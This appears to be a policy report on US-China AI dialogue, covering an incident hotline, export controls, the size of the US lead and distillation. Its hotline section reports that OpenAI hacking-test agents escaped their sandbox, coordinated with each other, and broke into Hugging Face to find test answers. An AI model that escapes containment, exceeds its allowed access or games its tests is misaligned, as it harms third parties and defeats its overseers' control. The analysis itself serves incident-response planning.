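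Former officials and participants in unofficial talks broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than 50 percent chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic on nearly every topic and thought the subjects more urgent.

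When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that current or near-future models could enable chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. Under the modest proposal that follows, a working group would take up one or two of them, starting with easy exchanges of information and moving on to technical cooperation if those went well.

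Thirteen people is a small sample, and all came through Kimmel's contacts or referrals. In a group of seven, one person who changes a score by two points moves the average by almost 0.3, which could easily reorder topics with close scores. The officials' group was also entirely American. The gap between the two groups is probably more informative than the exact ranking, but it has an obvious explanation, since people who give their time to unofficial talks tend to believe in them and former officials remember talks that failed.

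Chinese sources do support the top of the ranking. Tsinghua CISS also considers misuse the most likely area for early results. It proposes that the two governments agree on which kinds of critical infrastructure deserve protection and explore a voluntary list of AI cyber operations that neither would carry out. The list would go beyond what MacCarthy and Schonander want from the talks.

In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging test methods, red-teaming practice and incident reports, as long as the exchange is mutual. China would not accept a passive role in a framework that the United States designed alone. The same objection would apply to American proposals in which the United States mostly teaches China.

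### Unofficial talks

Track II meetings have laid much of the groundwork for this kind of dialogue, and they have continued through gaps in official contact. Kimmel cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West.

Two private foundations pay for the long-running talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, so neither government can end them by cutting a budget. Their most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, first published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls the glossary a modest contribution that survives political disruption because it is useful to both countries at home. Members of both delegations also jointly wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*,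 months before Bessent announced that the two governments would take up the same subject.

It is hard to tell how much these meetings influence governments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the Brookings-Tsinghua talks helped prepare the Geneva meeting. The Geneva meeting went badly, though, so helping to prepare it was a limited achievement. Brookings makes the narrower claim that unofficial experts can explore a new issue before their governments have settled positions on it. Official negotiators can't easily do that, because a government that has announced a position has to defend it.

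Scientists hold a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose statements go much further than anything officials have signed. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes several. In 2023 the participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In 2024 they warned that misuse and loss of control could threaten humanity's existence within our lifetimes. The statements are not binding, but they are evidence that leading scientists from both countries can agree on what the danger is.

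Unofficial (Track II) talks can also lack the right participants. Some bring together technology executives and retired officials, and the magazine article *MAD problem* reports participants' complaints that the technical experts needed to align standards were often absent. Sheehan would use Track II for less sensitive material and leave the rest to governments. That division is reasonable, but talks on easier subjects may achieve less.

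### Cheap talk, delay and good publicity

Critics say dialogue without commitments can produce only "cheap talk", game theorists' term for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and nobody can check. The record of voluntary promises partly supports them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. A year later, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

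Supporters of parallel safety can reply that they aren't asking for promises, so none can be broken. A testing method works just as well even if the person who explained it was insincere.

Follow-through is a harder problem for supporters of talks. A laboratory that has been taught to run a test may not run it, and others could find out only through some form of checking.

A second complaint is that talks help Beijing by delaying other measures. Kimmel reports that one vocal camp in Washington sees drawn-out negotiations as a way for China to preserve the status quo. That would be a serious problem if the United States put other measures on hold during talks. MacCarthy and Schonander see no need for it to do so, and they quote McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, as agreeing that even an escalation would not rule out cooperation on safety.

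Beijing may not accept a separation between dialogue and bargaining. Tsinghua CISS considers the main obstacle political and asks both countries to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before they meet. Washington issued its rule on foreign data centres in November, the month the next exchange was due. If China makes its attendance conditional on a pause in export controls, the dialogue will have become a negotiation. Sheehan advises walking away in that case, because a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly.

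Both governments may also want the talks mainly for the publicity. Kimmel accepts that each has reasons to meet and do nothing, such as filling out a thin summit statement or looking like a responsible power. But a public commitment from the leaders gives cautious officials permission to do practical work. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that dialogues between the two countries can last when they meet regularly, keep a narrow scope and give both sides something they value. A forum that existed only for show would be unlikely to keep giving both sides something they value for long.

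Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. It would fall short if a company, fearing a competitor, released a model it knew was dangerous, or if nobody knew how to make the next generation of models safe. Sheehan writes that even the world's leading AI scientists don't yet know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful, so the two governments have no such method to share.

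## How would an AI incident hotline work?

Each government's September text describes the incident channel in a single sentence. For a hotline to work, an AI company has to notice that something has gone wrong, and a law has to require it to tell its own government. Officials then have to decide whether the case is serious enough, and someone has to send a message to a known counterpart abroad, who has to do something useful with it. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The July break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of whether a hotline could do that, because OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published detailed accounts.

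### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards off, in an environment it believed was closed to the internet. Some of the problems may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and identified Hugging Face as a possible source of answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

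Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not who had launched them or which model they ran on, so it reported the attack to the police as the work of an unknown attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that leading commercial models refused to process the attack code, so its staff used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to reconstruct what the agents had done. Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026) says that many experts assumed a foreign government was probing American defences.

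On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later an alarm inside OpenAI led its investigators to the agents. On 20 July they sent Hugging Face the stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility the next day, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

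### Noticing and reporting

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken over an internal software server. It repaired the damage and restarted the hacking tests two days later. The leaders handling the repair did not realize that the agents had been working together, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

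OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into another company until a week after the agents had finished. A government can pass on only what a company has understood, and no arrangement between Washington and Beijing would have made OpenAI's staff understand the break-in sooner.

Once OpenAI knew about the incident, American law gave it little reason to tell officials. Bailey found that the incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI informed the European regulator, but they warn that future incidents may fall outside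 the duty to report.

China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But reporting systems remain underdeveloped in both countries, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh argue in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They would start building the channel anyway, because domestic rules may take too long to mature. Paul Triolo's view that the rules must come first looks stronger after July, because the weaknesses were all domestic.

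Companies can also warn victims without involving a government. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models, and governments ran some of the websites involved, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a mandate to set up secure channels for sharing information about flaws and threats, but it takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to NIST's *Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response*. Private notices work well when the recipient trusts the sender. A Chinese ministry that received an email from OpenAI about a break-in at one of its hospitals would also want to hear from the American government.

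### Which incidents would count

There is no official definition of a serious incident, but specialists have suggested several, three of them in interviews with VOA. The table applies each to the July break-in and to a smaller case from June, in which an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian government site for health statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

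| Who suggested it | What would count | Hugging Face | Australian site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge | An autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Yes | No, since Australia is a third country |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital | Probably not | No |
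| Melanie Sisson, Brookings | Accidents or unexpected behaviour in AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI | Yes, as an accident | Yes, as an accident |
| Elmgren and Koh | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Arguable | No |

Triolo's trigger would give the earliest warning because it depends on what an agent does, not on how much damage follows. It would also produce many messages. OpenAI alone found dozens of cases worth reporting to someone, and if even half had involved American or Chinese sites, the officials on the hotline would have struggled to pick out the urgent one.

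Under Chan's harm threshold, the hotline would rarely be used, but the message might come too late. On 11 July, nobody could have known whether the agents would stop once they had their test answers. Officials would also be arguing about the size of the damage while the agents were still active.

Sisson's categories matter because the two governments would respond very differently to an accident and an attack. Sisson adds that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance. But an accident in July looked like an attack for several days, so a workable rule has to cover incidents whose cause the caller doesn't yet know.

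Elmgren and Koh would avoid some of these problems with three tiers of use, based on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Routine cases could go into a regular exchange, which would keep the line in working order, and only emergencies would need an immediate message.

Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that the two countries should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report, according to The Free Press Journal. Gong wants incident reporting to be mandatory, whereas Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be voluntary. A voluntary channel is much easier to agree on, but a government could stay silent about its most embarrassing incident, and its rival could not tell from the silence whether anything had happened.

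### Who would call whom

It is not publicly known who would have answered a call if the channel had existed in July. Public statements don't include the names of the staff on either side or the procedure for handling an alert, according to EconoTimes. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the wider talks, but a finance chief would be an odd first contact for an overnight server intrusion. In early December the channel's status was still unclear, and the two men did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal.

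Elmgren and Koh suggest one arrangement, in which the State Department would lead on the American side because it already runs a centre that exchanges notices about nuclear risks. It would rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers, for technical knowledge. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. Under this arrangement, the news in July would have passed from OpenAI to CAISI, then to the State Department, the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration.

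That is a long route for an emergency, and three of the four handovers are between organisations that know little about how models work or nothing about the incident. Elmgren and Koh also consider making the Cyberspace Administration the lead host, so that a notice would reach technical staff without first going up the political hierarchy. The agency is a party body as well as a state one, which might put off American companies asked to share details. Godek and Elmgren propose a broader structure whose subgroups would include company representatives and both military and civilian officials. It would also agree definitions and review incidents afterwards.

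It is also difficult to decide what the message should include. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in software that many other organisations use. A full explanation would have given Beijing a method of attack before the supplier could fix them. A useful notice could omit the method and list only the addresses, accounts and times involved. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

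### What a call could have prevented

A hotline call could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which was over before OpenAI knew about it. Both companies are American, and their security teams settled the matter in a private conversation. Washington could have assured Beijing on 20 July that no foreign power was involved, but OpenAI published this a day later.

The case for a hotline is much stronger if the victim is Chinese. If the same agents had broken into a platform in Hangzhou to look for the answers, its investigators would have found traces of an OpenAI server in their records. Until OpenAI discovered the break-in a week later, the obvious explanation would have been an American attack. Chinese officials, who already suspect that Mythos is an offensive weapon, might have retaliated against an American network or pulled out of the summit that both governments were then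 preparing.

A message on the day OpenAI discovered the break-in could have told the Chinese whose agents these were, that the company was shutting down the test, and which stolen credentials to cancel. They could have checked the list of credentials against their own records, as Hugging Face did. A match would show that the caller knew about the break-in, but would not prove that it was an accident.

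This makes one of Elmgren and Koh's rules look too strict. They want the channel to carry only technical facts and not address who was responsible, because arguments over blame would wreck it. But the most valuable fact in July was OpenAI's admission that the agents were its own. The rule should let a government identify its own side's accidents.

### What the Cold War lines did

The usual model for an AI incident hotline is the one set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent urgent messages home by telegram, and he later recalled hoping that the courier would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes how the two governments then set up a direct link, which their leaders used during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet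 invasion of Afghanistan. In 1971 they also agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents and planned missile launches.

These arrangements made communication between governments faster. Each government controlled its own weapons and usually knew what they were doing, so it could give reliable information over a fast line. With AI, private companies have that knowledge, and in July even the company involved did not know what was happening. The 1971 agreement's threshold, a possible nuclear detonation, was also easier to apply, because few people would confuse one with an ordinary fault.

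The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement is a closer match in some ways, because it dealt with frequent, small and dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing and sometimes bumping each other. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks, to use common signals and to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. They reported incidents through their naval attachés and met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit ships or weapons. A US commission on AI and national security later proposed an equivalent for autonomous systems, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's armed forces, has cited the sea agreement as a model for managing the rivalry, according to Ruhl.

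The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement went further than a hotline because it changed how captains behaved before anything went wrong. An AI version might require companies to test hacking agents only on machines with no route to the internet, which would have helped more in the July incident than a hotline call. Ruhl suggests giving notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. The September texts include no such measures. The naval comparison is also limited because a warship's flag identifies its country, while Hugging Face could not tell whose agents it was fighting.

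Godek and Elmgren prefer a US-China precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from both sides meet to discuss safety at sea. Their main argument for it is that it has lasted. But it did not stop a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American surveillance plane in 2001, and Beijing suspended the meetings, along with other talks, over Taiwan in 2022.

It is hard to know how much any of these lines helped, because governments keep most crisis messages secret and nobody can know how the Six-Day War would have gone without the hotline. *Call me maybe*, a study of crisis lines between states, finds a clear theory of how they should work but little empirical evidence that they do.

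### The call that China did not take

During the 2023 balloon crisis, China's armed forces did not answer a call from US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin over the Defense Telephone Link, a military line dating from 2008. Kimmel thinks calls to an AI hotline could also go unanswered during a politically sensitive incident.

Calls on the older Beijing-Washington line also went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the 2001 collision, according to Elmgren and Koh. Chinese officials do not seem more willing to talk when China is the injured party, as in Belgrade, or the embarrassed one, as with the balloon. The defence line worked better in 2020, after American defence officials learned that China's armed forces feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley reportedly used it to assure his counterpart that none was coming. Beijing wanted that reassurance,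 and there was no public quarrel under way.

The defence line also needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. The agents' main assault on Hugging Face lasted about two days.

Elmgren and Koh would put an AI channel in civilian agencies, use it regularly for routine exchanges and confine it to technical matters, so that suspending it would be less attractive as a protest. This should help, but the climate talks that Beijing suspended in 2022 were civilian and technical too. Written notices might help more, because an official who has orders not to speak to the Americans can still read a message. The 1963 link between Washington and Moscow carried text.

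### A small request with small effects

Even people who doubt Beijing's good faith can accept a hotline, because neither government would have to slow its AI labs, reveal how many chips it has or trust the other's promises. Elmgren and Koh describe it as voluntary, with no enforceable commitments and no advantage to either side. They worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, and think the best protection is for both governments to fear the same accidents. Mythos seems to have brought the two governments closer to sharing that fear.

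The same features limit what a hotline can do, because nobody can inspect a country's companies for incidents its government has hidden. Elmgren and Koh would leave clearly hostile state attacks to other channels. Plans to slow AI development, such as the Center for American Progress's, require the two governments to act before an incident, while a hotline is used after one. A hotline could also give cover to a state that had attacked a foreign network on purpose. That state could call to apologise for an escaped test, and the victim could check the story only against its own records.

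## Should the United States widen its lead before it negotiates?

A limit on what China may build would require Beijing to give up far more than a hotline would, so advocates of a limit have to explain why Beijing would sign. One camp in Washington thinks it will sign only after it has given up hope of catching up, so the United States should widen its lead first. Chris McGuire made the fullest case for this view in an essay shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026.

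### McGuire's argument

McGuire grants that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries, and that preventing this will eventually take cooperation. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists, and it uses safety talks to seek American technology, as McGuire thinks it did in Geneva in 2024.
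2. As long as Beijing thinks it can catch up, and does not fear reprisals for cheating, it will neither accept limits that hold it back nor keep them.
3. Washington can take that hope away. Chinese companies depend on American computing power, and they get it through loopholes that Washington could close.
4. If Beijing saw a wide and growing gap, and regarded American AI as a profound threat, even modest limits on American AI would look like a good bargain. It would also keep the bargain, for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

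So Washington should tighten export controls now, confine any dialogue to safety, and leave the agreement for later.

McGuire considers two other ways to change Beijing's mind and rejects both. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that it honours a deal and does not turn its new capabilities on the United States. Or Washington could wait for a disaster that frightens Beijing, an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. McGuire writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before that crisis, but nine months after it their governments signed the hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have no memory of such a crisis, and waiting for one means risking a catastrophe.

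But Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in an interview with The Wire China that the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1956, six years before the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington did not trust Khrushchev then either. The agency inspects civilian nuclear material and never limited the superpowers' own weapons, though, so McGuire's argument still holds for agreements that restrict the most powerful countries.

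The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement made today, yet he expects Beijing to fear detection once American models are good enough. He does not explain how a better model would find a hidden data centre.

The events of 2026 offer a partial test. Anthropic's Mythos was close to what McGuire had in mind, an American capability that China lacked and feared, and within six months Chinese officials were in New York discussing AI incidents. They agreed only to steps that required no sacrifice. A frightening American lead seems to bring Beijing into talks, but there is no sign yet that it makes China accept limits.

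### How large is the lead?

In May 2026 McGuire estimated the American lead at eight months and thought that much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24, which he called "an eternity in AI development". The same month, Anthropic estimated a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States and its allies closed the gaps in chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models.

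Most estimates of the present gap are close to McGuire's. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks has said six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. These figures are based on public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead.

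Stanford University's 2026 AI Index is the outlier, describing the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. That percentage comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Arena's ratings have an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage difference between them means little. Voters asking everyday questions may also not notice a gap in skills such as hacking. American and British testers found that China's Kimi K3 performed well below the newest American models at cyber tasks.

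The gap in computing power is far wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents this year and Nvidia about 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, not far from McGuire's 2 percent for China against all American firms. But Chinese companies also import, smuggle and rent American chips, so the gap in usable compute is smaller. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China.

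China has no shortage of electricity, but its AI chips are less efficient than Nvidia's newest. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world (Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026)). Its analysts counted the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat, and therefore how many chips, the site could handle. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Chinese chips with the same power, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. A Chinese site using as much power as an American one would therefore have about 40 percent of its compute. The Horinger estimate doesn't include the American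 chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might become able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He gives no figure for the lead he wants, saying only that democracies should keep it "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. His forecast about AI agents is a problem for the strategy of getting ahead first. If it is right, the danger arrives between March and September 2027, before tighter limits on chip supply have had much time to work.

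### What the administration says and sells

Bessent made a shorter version of McGuire's argument in May, saying that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead" and that the lead was also why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. Trump goes further and holds that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

At the same time, the administration was allowing chip sales to China. Under the January 2026 rule, a seller of Nvidia's H200 must certify that enough chips remain for American buyers, have an American laboratory test every shipment, and show that the customer will block unauthorised users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*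 (2026). The H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so if these companies had all ordered their limit, they would have bought almost as much computing power as Huawei will make all year. A Council on Foreign Relations report calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Few of those orders came. TechRadar reported that Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who he thought were trying to build up their own chips and were "probably many years behind". According to Fudan University, Beijing did not want the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering, and did not want Washington to take a share of the revenue. It also did not want to build important infrastructure on a supply that Washington could cut off.

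The policy then tightened again. In late May the Commerce Department clarified that sellers also need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The November rule, which came days before Trump flew to Shenzhen, is much broader. It caps the rental of chips to Chinese companies and requires licences for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also requires Chinese designers to seek a licence before having their more advanced chips, including those for phones, made by foreign manufacturers such as TSMC.

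In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, McGuire welcomed the rule but identified a large loophole. The cap on rentals does not apply inside the United States, so Chinese companies could move their rented compute from Malaysia to Virginia. This matters because rented compute makes up two-fifths of China's total by ChinaTalk's estimate, well above the quarter that the Institute for Progress had projected.

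Enforcement is another weakness. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department stalled for months on blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The department acted on 23 November, after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed had forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Rhodium thinks the most likely future is a muddle in which Washington commits neither to selling nor to withholding.

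### The dispute over distillation

The US lead depends on more than chips. Distillation also helps Chinese companies narrow the gap, and on 23 April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of using it in "industrial-scale campaigns".

Training on another model's answers saves a trailing company an expensive step. American companies now use more than half their computing resources for reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts hard problems and learns from its successes, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that trains on the finished solutions skips most of the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

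Legitimate distillation is common. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and that OpenAI offers customers tools for it. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), which defends the Chinese companies, objects to the word "theft" because nobody broke into a server or copied any weights, and says that American companies routinely distil each other's models. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports that China's embassy called accusations against Moonshot AI entirely unfounded.

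The defenders are right that asking a model questions is different from stealing its weights. The American companies object to the lack of consent and the scale. In February Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges that it attributed to such campaigns. In September it reported more than 180 million messages in five months from five Chinese firms, 151 million of them from Alibaba's campaign. Some Chinese users reach Claude through resellers who route their requests through other countries and sell the conversations as training data.

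The strategic effect of distillation does not depend on whether it counts as theft. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this by about half. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Nobody has observed a world without it, and the first estimate rests on scarce evidence about how much it helped DeepSeek. Still, the estimates would help explain how China stays so close with so little compute. They also suggest that the United States cannot widen its lead simply by developing AI faster, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would speed up too.

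American companies have started to make distillation harder. They hide their models' step-by-step reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use, and Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90 to 99 percent fall in the data that distillers collect, at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. It expects distillers to find ways around the new barriers, and ChinaTalk describes two. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary. Distillers can also learn from the work a model does on a customer's computer, because a customer who has it write software can see every file it edits and every test it runs, even if the company hides its reasoning.

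### Have the controls worked?

Mallaby supported the chip controls in January 2023 because it seemed plausible that they would keep frontier AI out of China's hands. After an eight-day book tour of China in 2026, he concluded that the controls had failed. He told The Wire China that China was only six months behind.

He is right, judged by the goal he had in 2023. The United States imposed the controls in October 2022, and the gap has averaged about seven months since. McGuire makes the smaller claim that the controls have "materially slowed" China, which also has some support. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April that Chinese laboratories are short of compute, partly because of the controls and partly because they have less money. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up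 with the GPTs* (2026). The evidence is consistent with the controls having held China back while copying, smuggling and rented chips made up much of the loss. It is also consistent with the controls having done rather little, because nobody can see how Chinese companies would have fared with all the chips they wanted.

McGuire replies to Mallaby that the computing power needed for a leading model keeps growing, so a shortage that Chinese companies could work around in 2025 will hurt them more each year. He adds that the controls will matter even more if distillation also becomes harder.

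The Institute for Progress figures allow a rough check on whether the lead could reach McGuire's 18 to 24 months. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the American advantage in 2027, which would lengthen the lead from McGuire's eight months to about 11. Ending distillation might add another six or seven, for a total of about 18. By the same arithmetic, a 24-month lead would require almost 170 times as much compute as China has, even with no distillation. An 18-month lead therefore looks attainable only if Washington closes the loopholes in the chip controls and the companies also stop distillation, and 24 months looks optimistic. The lead could grow faster if AI takes over more of AI research, because extra compute would then supply extra researchers.

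### Would more pressure backfire?

The most common objection is that export controls push China to make its own chips, and Chinese chips did make up more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. Huang argued for years that the United States would do better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. He also argued that China already had enough computing power because it could connect more of its weaker chips.

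That is a large share, but the supply is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, because the controls keep China from buying the machines that print the finest circuits. For now, the tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. With so few chips, Huawei can't do much to make up for their weakness by connecting more of them.

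Beijing's behaviour over the H200 also weakens Huang's argument. Washington offered to sell the chip, and Chinese companies mostly declined. If China will build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, withholding them does not create that ambition, although it may make China feel more urgency and spend more.

Rhodium Group has modelled how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies:

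| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China struggles to expand chipmaking | 2030, if China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional: Chinese companies rent American compute through US cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict: no H200 sales, and real enforcement against smuggling and remote access | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose Huang is right that strict controls make Chinese chipmaking succeed, and that it would have struggled without them. The strict policy and the transactional one would then both leave a fivefold gap in 2030, but the strict policy would have kept the gap wider in 2027. The two policies come out level in 2030 only if the theory is entirely true, and people who expect the decisive years to come before then have little reason to find it persuasive.

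Retaliation is a more immediate danger. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, which go into missiles and drones, and American data centres contain many Chinese components. Chan told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" now that Beijing has more effective tools of its own. McGuire's essay does not discuss this danger. Maximum pressure would endanger the truce on tariffs and rare earths.

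Pressure also confirms Beijing's suspicions. Mallaby writes that the controls look like "an act of aggression" from China, since they cover chipmaking machines and American advisers as well as chips. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could make Chinese leaders think their chance to act is running out. McGuire wants Beijing to regard American AI as a profound risk to its security. His essay assumes that this belief would lead Beijing to bargain, but it could also lead Beijing to strike.

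So far the talks have continued despite the pressure. The New York meeting went ahead 12 days after American agencies accused Chinese firms of malicious distillation, and Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen days after the November rule appeared. But Xi may have been waiting to see whether Trump would enforce the rule.

### Would a leader far ahead still want a deal?

If the strategy worked, Washington would hold an 18-month lead and Beijing would be asking for terms, but an American president might not want to offer any. A president who believes that winning in AI means winning the wider rivalry with China would have little reason to negotiate away a victory that looked close.

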